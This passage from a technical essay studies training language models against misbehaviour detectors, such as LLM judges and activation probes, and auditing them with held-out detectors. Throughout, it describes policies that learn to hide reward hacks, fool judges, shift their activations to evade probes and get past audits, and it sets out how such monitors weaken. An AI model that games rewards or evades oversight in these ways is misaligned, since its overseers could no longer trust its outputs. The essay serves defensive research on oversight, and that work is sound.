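Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 perform almost identically as judges on stored samples, but GLM 5.1, the more capable model, held up much better during training. The other judges fitted the same pattern, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. A short trial run against each judge is therefore more useful to a developer choosing between them than a ranking on stored samples.

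Letting a judge reason before it gives a score had mixed effects. It made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, Qwen3 235B was no longer misled by many of the features that had been associated with its mistakes. GLM 5.1 with reasoning did badly on answers that had no explanation outside the code, where it did better without reasoning. It also seemed more likely to accept comments that justified the hack. Since the two versions of GLM 5.1 did badly on different answers, they might work well as a pair, but nobody seems to have tested this.

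Using a judge that reasons can also make a failure harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the policy's answers fooled both the judge and the gold judge, the model the researchers used to measure true quality.

### Using up the auditors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training may be safe if the detectors are strong and varied enough. It discusses Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, which found that a model trained against an output detector and a reasoning detector together gained nothing from its reasoning. This result is some evidence that the pair was hard for that model to get around in that setting, but it doesn't show that a more capable model or a longer training run would also fail to get around them.

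Every detector that a developer adds to training is one fewer for auditing. If the developer trains on two of the three independent detectors with 80% recall from the earlier example, and flags an answer when either fires, 4% of hacks get through. Adding the third to training reduces this to 0.8%. If the developer keeps it for the audit instead, it flags four-fifths of the hacks that got through. The third detector catches the same hacks either way, but in training its results update the policy instead of informing the developer.

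Each detector added to training also contributes less than the one before. The first reduces missed hacks by 80 percentage points, the second by 16, and the third by only 3.2. The first detector kept for auditing may be the developer's only way to check whether the others still work, so the last detector is usually more useful for auditing than for training.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first two detectors miss 12% of hacks and all three miss 10.4%. The third would therefore catch only about 13% of the hacks that got past the other two, which makes it nearly useless for either training or auditing. Even these figures are optimistic for an audit, because a policy that learns to evade the detectors used in training can also evade detectors it never trained against. The detector whose errors overlap least with the others' would add the most to training, but it is also the best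 auditor for the same reason, so the developer should normally reserve it for auditing.

Developers will be most tempted to add a detector when the ones already in training are too weak to make honesty more rewarding than hacking. In the coding task, with a 35% solve rate, one detector with 60% recall and 5% false positives needs a penalty of at least 3.5 to do this. Two independent detectors like it need only 2.6 if either can trigger the penalty. But with one detector, raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would also make honesty more rewarding on average, and would leave the second detector free for auditing. That is a reasonable choice if the first detector's mistakes are fairly random. If they are systematic, a larger penalty won't help with the hacks that detector misses, and the developer has a stronger case for adding one that catches them.

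To measure how much the errors overlap, a developer can run every detector on the same set of known hacks. If each of three detectors misses 40 out of 200, independent errors would leave one or two hacks that all three miss. If all three miss the same 20 hacks, the correlation in the simple model is about 0.5, and combining the detectors helps much less than their separate miss rates suggest. The developer should then repeat the test on hacks from a small pilot run trained against the combination, because those are the hacks the policy learns to produce when the reward includes several detectors.

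## Keeping the detector fixed or retraining it during the run

The policy changes at every training step, but the detectors usually stay fixed. A probe fitted before training is therefore eventually used on a different model from the one it was fitted to. The developer can accept this, run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, or keep fitting new probes during the run.

### Which model the probe reads

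In the simplest arrangement, the policy writes an answer and a fixed probe scores the policy's own activations. Training can then produce both semantic evasion, through the text, and representation evasion, through the activations. Wong and colleagues used this arrangement because they consider it the most realistic for large training runs. It takes some engineering, because a developer has to build the probe into the software that generates answers or run each finished answer through the model again.

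In the second arrangement, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The policy writes an answer, the frozen copy reads the text, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. The policy gets no reward for shifting its activations, because the probe doesn't score them. This makes representation evasion impossible, but semantic evasion is as easy as before.

A frozen copy takes fewer extra computing resources than it seems to. A run with a KL penalty already passes every answer through the starting model to calculate the divergence, and the probe can use the activations from that pass. If the developer trains only a small set of add-on weights, as Wong and colleagues did, switching them off gives the original model.

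The larger drawback of running the probe on a frozen copy is that the probe loses access to what the policy itself computes. It becomes a text classifier that takes little compute and gives the same text the same score, whoever wrote it. If one policy gets a date wrong by mistake and another writes the same wrong date knowingly, both receive the same score. Nanda's main reason for using internals in training was to learn whether a model behaved well for the right reasons, and using a frozen copy mostly gives that up.

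In the third arrangement, the developer periodically pauses training, samples answers from the current policy, labels them, fits a new probe to the current activations and sets a new threshold. This addresses both shifted activations and hacks that the probe never recognised. The developer can correct for shifted activations without new labels by running the old labelled answers through the current policy and refitting the probe, though using a frozen copy already prevents that problem. Catching the unrecognised hacks requires new labelled examples of them.

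Those examples are hardest to find early, while hacks are still rare, which is also when they would help most. The missed hacks are among the unflagged answers, so reviewers have to read a random sample of these. If 1% of unflagged answers are hacks, finding 300 takes about 30,000 reviews. If 20% are hacks, it takes 1,500, but by then hacking is well established. Hacking can also become widespread between retrainings. If it doubles every 10 steps, it grows from 1 in 1,000 answers to more than half of them in about 90 steps, so a developer who retrains every 100 steps could miss the entire rise.

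The developer can also combine the last two arrangements by retraining the probe on the frozen copy's activations.

| Arrangement | Representation evasion | Semantic evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe on the policy | Possible | Possible | Getting the activations |
| Fixed probe on a frozen copy | Impossible | Possible | No view of what the policy itself computes |
| Probe retrained on the policy | Corrected at each refresh | Corrected for newly labelled hacks | Labels, and perhaps less readable activations |
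| Probe retrained on a frozen copy | Impossible | Corrected for newly labelled hacks | Labels, and no view of what the policy itself computes |

An LLM judge reads only text, so a fixed judge belongs in the second row. A developer can update the judge by adding newly found hacks to its prompt or by fine-tuning it on them, and a judge updated this way belongs in the fourth row. If the judge reads the chain of thought, each update also puts new training pressure on the reasoning.

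### Probes as a reward for accuracy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the frozen copy in a task where probes supplied most of the reward. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, to make fewer false claims in long answers to factual questions. Checking each claim with a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate a checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

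One pair of probes found factual claims in the policy's answer and estimated which were false. The policy then reconsidered each suspect claim separately and chose to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. During training, the two reward probes read the original model's activations, never the policy's.

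The full system cut false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims unprompted, 13 from the retractions and corrections, and 35 from their effect on the rest of the answer, because the policy became more careful after reading its own corrections. The system also drew 32 responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to help pick the best. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no training, cut false claims by about 31%, so a good part of the gain doesn't depend on training against probes.

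The policy doesn't seem to have exploited the reward probes. According to Gemini's checks, the policy's corrections kept improving through most of the 360 steps. The policy also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't lowered its error rate by saying less. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, which weakens these checks because a policy could learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

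Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the policy's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were practically the same. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a single seed and tested only how the probes rank responses. If every score had fallen by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same, but a fixed threshold would have stopped working. Shifting its activations also did not raise the policy's reward, so the test can't show what would have happened if the probes had read the policy's activations during training.

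The other probes, used to detect false claims, were not part of the reward. On the trained policy, they caught 56% to 61% of false claims, and 85% to 88% of their flags were correct. These figures can't be fairly compared with the classification probe's AUROC of 0.94 before training, because Gemini had marked out the claims for that probe.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, and accept that more training might change this. The task probably helped, because the policy could nearly always earn reward honestly by retracting a doubtful claim. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, by contrast, the policy could solve only about a fifth of the problems at the start.

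### Nanda's argument against retraining

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says he is more worried about regularly retraining the probe, for example every 100 steps, than about keeping it fixed. He expects retraining to make the penalty work better, because the policy can't avoid it by shifting its activations once. But he also thinks retraining will probably produce models whose internal information is hard for any probe to read, which could break other interpretability tools too. If the probe stays fixed during training, he thinks a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model.

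A simplified calculation shows why the difference could be large. Suppose hacks and honest answers differ on average by some vector in the activations, with the same spread in every direction. A linear probe measures only the part of that difference that lies along its own direction. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the standard probe had a d′ of about 1.4, while a probe fitted to real hacks from the task had an AUROC of 0.983, or a d′ of about 3.0. Take 3.0 as the whole difference. If the policy removes only the part that the standard probe reads, Pythagoras' theorem gives what is left:

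remaining d′ = √(3.0² − 1.4²) ≈ 2.65

A new probe could then reach an AUROC of 0.97, far above the standard probe's best. But if the developer refits the probe to the current activations, its direction lies almost exactly along the remaining difference. If it captures 95% of the d′ of 2.65 and the policy evades it too, the remaining d′ is about 0.83, for an AUROC of 0.72. Another round of refitting and evasion reduces d′ to 0.26 and the AUROC to 0.57, close to chance. To evade a better-fitting probe, the policy has to remove or disguise more information.

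Real activations are more complicated, and a policy may need the information it would have to remove to evade the detector. A LessWrong post, *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to ...*, argues that the harm depends mainly on how well the model can disguise the relevant features without impairing its own reasoning. On this view, retraining is most dangerous with simple hacks that the policy can produce without much planning, because a hack that requires real planning has to be represented somewhere in the model.

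One commenter on Nanda's post thought his position was inconsistent. Training against a probe can make the model behave well, shift its activations in a way that a new probe can still read, or shift them in a way that no such probe can read. Nanda accepts the risk of the third outcome when first training against a probe. The commenter argued that the second outcome would show only that the model shifts its activations in readable ways, so retraining the probe and continuing would carry much the same risk. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on the model to make its activations unreadable, and that they will eventually become so.

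Both can be right. Suppose each refresh carries a 5% risk of the third outcome. With three refreshes in a 400-step run, the risk of it happening at least once is 14%. Refreshing every 10 steps means 39 refreshes and raises that risk to 86%. The risk per refresh would presumably be lower at shorter intervals, because the policy has less time to adapt, but nobody knows by how much.

Some evidence supports the second half of Nanda's argument, that a new probe works after training against a fixed one. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that retraining probes after optimisation often restored similar detection accuracy, which left little need for an ensemble of different probes. However, toxic language is easier to detect than deception because it is visible in the text. Wong and colleagues found that drift was strongly negative at the penalised layer, while probes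 at two later layers, 27 and 35, gave slightly higher scores than before. This suggests the policy had not erased the information throughout the network, although an average score doesn't measure how well those probes still separated hacks from honest answers.

There seems to be no direct evidence for the first half of the claim, that retraining works better but makes activations unreadable. The closest result concerns probe design. The toxicity paper cites work by Gupta and Jenner suggesting that attention-based and max-pooling probes, which pick out the most informative parts of an answer instead of averaging over all of it, are harder to evade. Wong and colleagues used a probe of this kind because simpler ones were easy to evade as answers grew longer, but their policy still learned to shift its activations. So with a better probe, developers may still have to choose whether to retrain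 it.

Retraining the probe during the run also makes a newly fitted probe less useful for the audit. If the probe stayed fixed, a new one is a fairly independent check, because the policy never trained against it. If the probe was refitted regularly, the policy has already trained against a series of new probes, and the audit probe is the next in that series. A developer who retrains during the run should therefore plan to audit with a method other than a new probe.

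Nanda and his commenters also disagree about how hard retraining would be to implement. He expects it to be very annoying in the middle of a frontier run. One commenter thought regular retraining was "not really that bad", and estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Neither estimate includes the cost of labels.

### A probe fitted to the policy's own hacks

Wong and colleagues came closest to testing a refreshed detector when they fitted a probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs. They used about 6,300 labelled examples, made up of the policies' answers at step 400 to problems kept out of training and answers from the original model. On other answers from the same sources, the probe caught 92% of hacks, and 92% of its flags were correct. The table compares penalties based on this in-domain probe with those based on the standard, out-of-domain one.

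| Probe and seeds | Did hacking take over? | Drift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain, same three seeds | No | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| In-domain, seven new seeds | No | −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) |
| Out-of-domain | In most runs | −0.24 (−0.37 to −0.12) |

The interval for the new seeds lies inside the one for the out-of-domain probe, so we can't conclude that the in-domain probe caused more drift. But it clearly didn't prevent drift. The policy learned to shift its activations even though little more than the order of the problems had changed. Wong and colleagues infer that a probe can rule out evasion only if it targets a particular run very closely, which they consider impractical in production.

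The result for the new seeds may be a better guide to how a refreshed probe would perform than the result for the same seeds. A refreshed probe can learn only from what the policy has done so far, whereas the in-domain probe had learned from hacks at the end of the same-seed runs before the penalised versions began. The same-seed result may therefore be weak support for refreshing, even though a refreshed probe also learns from the run it will penalise.

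In those seven runs, the drift appeared even though hacking never took over, so much of it probably came from the policy lowering the scores of honest answers. A refresh would have found few new hacks to learn from. It would have corrected the drift, but training would then have rewarded the policy for drifting again. If refreshing does make activations harder to read, refreshing on a fixed schedule would do this even in a run with no hacks to catch. It makes more sense to refresh only when a check on unflagged answers finds hacks that the probe misses.

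### Reward models retrained between rounds

Developers have much more experience retraining reward models. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, which are mostly mediocre, and becomes unreliable when the policy starts producing answers that score higher. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the usual remedy, in which people label new answers from the updated policy, the developer retrains the reward model on them, and policy training resumes. The review calls this effective but expensive and slow.

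In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well retraining the reward model works over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the standard reward model had 70 million, while a gold model with 7 billion stood in for human judgement. In each round, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

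Each round of retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. In the first round, the gold scores of policies that moved far from the starting model collapsed below zero, while after four rounds they stayed positive at the same distance. Retraining delayed and reduced overoptimisation, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried. Within every round, the reward model became less accurate again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers the reward model was trained on.

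Training each new reward model on the data from all the rounds so far worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round. Averaging the old and new reward models' scores did no better than using the newest model alone. This suggests keeping every labelled hack from earlier in the run when retraining a detector. Otherwise the policy might return to an old hack that the newest detector wasn't trained on.

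The policy's starting point mattered just as much. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust option. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept getting new data. Mixing the old and new policies' weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Refreshing a detector mid-run most resembles continuing from the last policy, the option that did worst. If a refresh reveals that hacking has already spread, the developer should probably also return to a saved policy from before the hacking began.

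Two differences limit the comparison. The gold model supplied correct labels for free, whereas a developer looking for concealed hacks has to pay for labels, some of which will be wrong. Reward models also process text with their own networks, so Wolf and colleagues' results are not evidence about whether retraining a probe makes the policy's activations unreadable.

### An experiment on refreshing

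No published study appears to have compared schedules for refreshing a misbehaviour detector. Wong and colleagues' coding task would suit such a comparison, because it labels every answer exactly and at no cost. The experiment would need six sets of runs. One would have no penalty. Two would use a fixed probe, applied to the policy in one set and to a frozen copy of the policy in the other. The remaining three would retrain the probe during the run. Two of these would apply it to the policy, retraining every 100 steps in one set and every 25 in the other, and the third would apply it to a frozen copy, retraining every 100 steps. With ten seeds per set, that makes 60 runs, or about 480 to 720 hours on one H200 chip.

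All three retraining sets should get the same total number of labels, or the more frequent schedule would benefit from extra data. The researchers should also decide whether to draw those labels from all answers, which shows what retraining can do at best, or only from flagged ones, which shows what happens when nobody looks for misbehaviour the detector missed.

The researchers would record when hacking begins in each run and how much remains at the end. They would then fit new probes of several kinds, at several layers, to every finished policy. Some policies may never have hacked, so every policy would read the same stored hacks and honest answers, taken from the runs without a penalty. If the new probes are much worse at separating hacks from honest answers in policies trained against a retrained probe than in those trained against a fixed one, Nanda's worry is justified. A policy may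 process hacks differently when writing them than when reading them, so the researchers should also prompt each policy to hack and repeat the test on what it writes. Probes for an unrelated trait, such as flattery, would show whether the damage extends beyond hacking.

The most useful test for a developer would compare retraining the probe on the policy's activations with retraining it on a frozen copy's. Retraining on a frozen copy gives the policy no reward for making its own activations unreadable, so Nanda's objection mostly doesn't apply. If this suppressed hacking about as well, there would be little reason to retrain on the policy's activations. Until someone runs the test, a developer who has to retrain a probe should use the frozen copy.

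## Running a combined design and deciding when to stop

Most detector experiments change one thing at a time, but a developer has to choose the detectors, threshold, penalty and training tasks together. Wong and colleagues seem to have run the only published test of a combined design. They used what they had learned from the coding task to redesign training for their other two tasks, where the policy hacks by flattering patients or inventing facts for biographies.

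They lowered the detector's threshold to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest training tasks with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge in the runs that used one, and replaced the penalty with screening in the runs that used a probe.

| Task and detector | Plain penalty | Fall in hacking with the combined design | Which changes helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points | All of them |
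| Medical answers, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points | All of them |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points | Easier tasks and screening made it slightly worse |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points | The lower threshold and stronger judge were essential |

The falls are relative to runs without a detector. Both medical designs brought hacking down to the rate in runs without the loophole.

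The biography probe's result was weak because the probe missed many hacks, and a better design around a detector can't make up for hacks it doesn't detect. Lowering the threshold raised the medical probe's recall on stored answers from 18% to 75%, but raised the biography probe's only from 62% to 68%. The biography probe's recall during training was much lower still.

Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, with no measured loss. In the biographies task, the policy trained with the successful judge scored 0.32 for correctness, compared with 0.11 without a detector and 0.49 without the loophole. They report only final hacking rates and performance for these two tasks, so we don't know when hacking began or whether a held-out detector would still have worked.

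### Before the run

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a developer trains a coding model for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. An answer earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

The developer starts by closing loopholes, because hacks that no longer work don't need to be detected. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a production team that removed leaked solutions from its coding environments and cut off network access, then set a dedicated agent to search for remaining exploits. The agent found many that had not appeared in earlier training runs. The team repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

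In the invented run, a similar agent finds exploits in 240 of the 2,000 tasks, and after three rounds of repairs it finds none. But the policy will write 307,200 answers during training, many more attempts than the agent made, so the developer assumes some loopholes remain.

Five pilot runs follow, using a smaller model and no detector in the reward. Concealed and open hacks together rise above 5% of answers at step 120, 150, 180, 240 or 310, depending on the run. The pilots also provide 1,000 labelled hacks for testing the detectors, and serve as controls for judging later changes in the detectors' scores.

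Small pilot runs can help predict when hacking will set in during a larger run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) sorted the answers in each run into correct, hacking and other, and fitted a simulator to how those proportions changed on each problem from step to step. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. From ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between seeds.

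The hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of onset, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Sampling more answers per problem and ordering the problems from easy to hard both made onset earlier. By searching for a better order of the same problems, Deng and colleagues trained policies for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The new order delayed hacking but didn't prevent it, so it is useful to a developer who plans to stop before onset. These results also concern detectable hacks in runs that don't penalise them, so concealment in a penalised run could begin at a quite different time.

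The result on ordering complicates Wong and colleagues' suggestion to use easier problems or curriculum learning. Curriculum learning usually means starting with easy problems, but they tested only easier problem sets. Until someone tests both together, mixing easy problems in throughout the run looks safer than using them all at the start.

### Detectors, penalty and threshold

The developer has three detectors: an output judge that reads the code and actions, a reasoning judge that reads the chain of thought, and a probe. The developer trains against the output judge because it is strong and the hacks themselves are visible in its input, and uses the reasoning judge for audits during the run. Nobody looks at the probe's scores on the policy until the end.

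The developer tests this split in a second set of five small runs, adding the output judge's penalty to the reward. The reasoning judge's d′ falls by 0.3 more than in the pilots without a penalty, and the probe's falls by 0.2 more. The developer accepts these losses. If either d′ had fallen by 1.5, that detector would have been useless for the audit, and the developer would have had to change the split.

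The developer uses a penalty because the training detector is a judge. If it were a probe, screening at a lenient threshold would be better.

On the stored hacks and a matching set of honest answers, the developer compares three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 2% |
| Middle | 80% | 6% |
| Lenient | 90% | 20% |

The middle threshold needs the smallest penalty to make hacking unprofitable. A penalty of 1.35 is enough there, even on problems that the policy never solves. The developer sets the penalty at 1.5.

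A false-positive rate measured on stored answers can be misleading, so the developer checks it again early in the run. Wong and colleagues suggest looking at the first 15 to 20 steps, before hacking has spread, when nearly every alarm is false. Here the judge flags 9% of answers in the first 20 steps instead of the expected 6%. That raises the smallest workable penalty to 1.41, so the setting of 1.5 still works, but with a smaller margin.

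### What the logs can show

At every step, the developer records the share of answers that pass, the share that the output judge flags, the distribution of the judge's scores, and the length of the answers. The developer also saves the policy every 25 steps along with all its answers.

It is hard to tell from ordinary training curves whether a model is hacking. *EvalStop* (2026), a paper on stopping overoptimised training runs on shared computing clusters, compares several stopping rules. One rule stopped runs when the training loss levelled off, but only about 52% of the runs it stopped were hacking, because the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy runs.

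The detector's own record is more useful but can also mislead, because most changes in it have an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Sign in the logs | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms fall while passes rise | The policy is solving more problems | It is hiding its hacks | Unflagged passes, using tests the policy can't reach |
| Scores fall on honest answers | The answers have become clearer | The policy is learning to lower its scores | Recall on known hacks |
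| Alarms rise sharply | The answers have changed in length or style | Open hacking is spreading | A random sample of flagged answers |
| Alarms and passes fall together | The current problems are harder | The policy is collapsing into worthless answers | The shortest and longest answers |
| Passes jump on problems nobody expected it to solve | A real improvement | A new hack | Those answers, before any others |
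| Explanations or stock phrases spread | A harmless habit | Text that sways the judge | The same feature in the pilots |

With screening, a sharp rise in alarms is a reason to pause the run at once.

For the last row, a developer could adapt a tool built by Wong and colleagues. A language model compares answers from the monitored runs with answers from control runs, lists features that distinguish them, and merges duplicates. Another model then scores a sample of answers for each feature. The researchers kept the answers from within 40 steps of the point where hacking took over. A developer who doesn't know when that happened could instead compare every hundredth step with the pilots, though this would be rougher.

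By step 300 of the hypothetical run, the share of answers that pass has risen from 40% to 60%, and the share the training judge flags has fallen from 9% to 3%. This fits the first row, but the training judge's scores can't show which explanation is right.

### How often to look at the audit detectors

In the six-detector experiment with Qwen3-8B, the detectors that got worse usually did so over a stretch of training instead of all at once. Checking a held-out detector several times therefore gives the developer a chance to notice the decline while the detector can still catch some misbehaviour. Suppose it starts with a d′ of 3 and loses 0.5 every 100 steps. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, its recall falls from 91% to 64% by step 200 and 26% by step 400. By step 600 it does no better than chance. A developer who first checked it then would see very few alarms and could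 easily mistake that for success.

Each time a developer uses an audit result to decide whether to change the run, it puts some selection pressure on the audit. Suppose an audit lets through 5% of policies that conceal their hacking, and the developer restarts the run after each failed audit without fixing the cause. The chance that a hacking policy eventually passes is 14% with three attempts and 40% with ten. Restarting until a policy passes selects for policies that get past the audit, even though the audit detector never supplied a reward.

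Checking more often also causes more false alarms. A rule that wrongly stops a healthy run 2% of the time at each check will do so in about 6% of runs with three checks and 33% of runs with twenty. *EvalStop*, however, ran evaluations every 5% of training, or twenty in a full run, which caught overoptimisation earlier and saved 24% of the planned computation. That schedule suits a routine quality measure that the developer can allow to become less reliable with use, but it is too frequent for a detector that has to give independent evidence at the end.

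How the developer uses the audit result matters more than how often they check it. If the audit can only stop the run, each check gives it one chance to influence the final model. But a developer who adjusts the penalty or the task mix until the audit score improves has made the audit part of training. Choosing the saved policy with the best audit score is a milder version of the same mistake, since the best of twenty scores may be due to luck.

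The developer in the example limits the pressure with a few rules, all written down before step 1:

- The audit team looks at steps 150, 300 and 450, and opens the probe only at step 600.
- The training team learns whether the run passed, and sees examples only if it failed.
- The developer may restart the run at most twice.
- Nobody changes the stopping rule after the first look.

The first check comes soon after the earliest point at which hacking began in the pilot runs. The penalty should delay the start of hacking, though it may also make hacking harder to see.

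### A stopping rule with known error rates

At each look, reviewers read 300 randomly chosen answers that passed the tests without an alarm, and they stop the run if at least five are hacks. If the true share of hacks among such answers is 0.5%, the chance of finding five or more is just under 2%. If it is 3%, the chance is about 95%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every hack they read, so the rule's real power is somewhat lower.

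The sample has to be this large. In their study of scoring rubrics, Wang and colleagues used a baseline in which a language model read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They dated the onset of hacking to the earliest suspicious step that later steps supported. Requiring later support is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. But if 5% of answers are hacks, a sample of three will include at least one only 14% of the time, so this method will tend to miss hacking until it is common.

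The reviewers' count measures only the policy, so the audit team measures the reasoning judge separately, using 200 tasks that each have a known loophole and hidden tests. The policy never trains on these tasks. At each look, it writes 16 answers to each task, and the hidden tests identify the hacks. The team needs fresh hacks because a judge gives a stored text roughly the same score however much the policy has changed. (Training can, however, change how a probe on the policy's own activations scores an old text.) The rule also stops the run if the reasoning judge's d′ falls below 2.

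| Step | Answers that pass | Flagged by output judge | Hacks among 300 unflagged passes | Reasoning judge's d′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 9% | – | 3.0 | – |
| 150 | 51% | 6% | 1 | 2.8 | Pass |
| 300 | 60% | 3% | 4 | 2.3 | Pass |
| 450 | 71% | 2% | 17 | 1.6 | Stop |

At step 150, the hidden tests identify only 32 hacks, so d′ is uncertain by about 0.35 either way and the fall from 3.0 to 2.8 is too small to interpret yet. At step 300, the count of four hacks is one short of the limit and the reasoning judge's performance is clearly declining, but the run passes under the rule, so the developer lets it continue. Stopping early on a hunch would have saved up to 150 steps here, but a developer who makes such exceptions will also be tempted to let a run continue when it fails by one hack.

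At step 450 both conditions fail. The reasoning judge would catch about 48% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, down from 91%. If the decline had continued at the same pace until step 600, the judge would have caught about 23%.

A production team may not have a comparable measure. In Xiaomi's final training run, a grader looked for answers that depended on a leaked or outside solution, and the confirmed share stayed below 2%. *MiMo-V2.6* gives a batch size of about 25,000 answers, so 2% could mean 500 confirmed hacks in one step, and the figure can't include hacks that the grader missed. The team gave confirmed hacks zero reward, the same as honest failures. Under that rule in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model lost no reward by trying to cheat. Xiaomi's team also regularly audited the policy's work offline and used the audits to repair environments. These audits could catch hacks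 that the grader missed, but the published share doesn't show how many they found.

### Responding to a failed audit

The quickest response is to return to a saved policy from before the hacking began, which is often earlier than the last policy to pass the audit. In the example, the audit team now knows what the hack looks like, so it searches the stored answers and finds that the hack first appears at step 210. The policy that passed the audit at step 300 had therefore been learning the hack for 90 steps. The developer goes back to step 200 and loses 250 steps of training. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, recommends this kind of search through old logs with improved detectors.

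Rolling back does not fix the cause, so if the loophole and the detector stay the same, the policy will probably learn the hack again, as it did in all five pilots. The odds of success depend on how far back the developer goes and how much the developer has learned from the audit about what went wrong.

Repairing the environment addresses the cause and puts very little pressure on the detectors, but it closes only one loophole and doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If training had continued from step 450 with the loophole closed, the policy would have kept whatever it had learned about hiding hacks from the output judge and could have used it on the next loophole. Repair and rollback therefore work much better together than separately.

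The developer could also add the 17 hacks to the output judge's prompt so that the penalty covers them. This is easy, but it feeds the audit's findings into the reward, and the policy may only learn to hack in another way. After doing this, the developer should treat the audit's examples as training data and find new ones.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours retraining the model on principles drawn from the failure over penalising it. This retraining tries to change the underlying habit. Because the principles rule out a whole class of misbehaviour instead of one trick, they should also cover versions that no detector has caught. The post lists a related method in which the model sees the scoring results, explains what it should have done, and uses the explanation to write a better answer. The developer then trains the model to produce that answer without the explanation.

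Xiaomi tried something similar before reinforcement learning. The team collected hacks from early experiments, had the model reflect on and correct the faulty reasoning, and trained on the corrected versions. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment, but gives no figure. Neither source offers evidence that such training avoids concealment, and the model may learn to write reasoning that only sounds corrected. A developer who uses this training in response to a failed audit should no longer count the chain of thought as fully held out.

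Another proposal leaves the misbehaviour visible. When the detector flags an answer, the developer asks the model to try again without misbehaving, and trains only on the second attempt. The first attempt isn't penalised, so training puts little pressure on the model to disguise its misbehaviour, and the detector should keep working. If the share of flagged first attempts falls anyway, the developer can tell that the training has spread to them. The drawback is that the model still misbehaves on first attempts, so the detector has to stay in use.

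Discarding the model is the most expensive response and preserves the most evidence. By MacDermott's calculation, a model that passes an audit after others have failed is still fairly likely to be aligned, if the developer doesn't tailor the next attempt to the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* leans towards discarding a model caught scheming, though it accepts that the cost may be unacceptable to some developers. Discarding the model is usually excessive for ordinary reward hacking with a known cause and a clean earlier policy.

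The developer in the example returns to step 200, closes the loophole and leaves the output judge unchanged. This uses one of the two restarts. The audit team draws new samples at steps 300 and 450 and finds one hack in the first and two in the second. The reasoning judge's d′ stays similar, at 2.7 and then 2.5.

### Opening the last detector

Before the audit team uses the probe at step 600, it checks whether the probe still works by running the stored hacks from the pilots through the final policy. The probe catches 84% of them, compared with 88% before training. If it had caught only 50%, a clean result would have been much weaker evidence that the policy wasn't hacking.

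The probe then flags 120 of 6,000 previously unflagged answers, close to its usual false-positive rate of 2%. Reviewers read all 120 and find three hacks. Adjusted for the probe's recall, that suggests about four hacks in the 6,000 answers, or 0.06%. This estimate assumes that the policy's new hacks resemble the old ones, so the reviewers also read 300 answers that neither detector flagged, and find no hacks.

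If the probe had detected widespread hacking, the developer could not have repaired the run and then used the same probe to approve the result. The audit team would have needed a new sealed detector built from different examples, or the developer would have had to discard the model.
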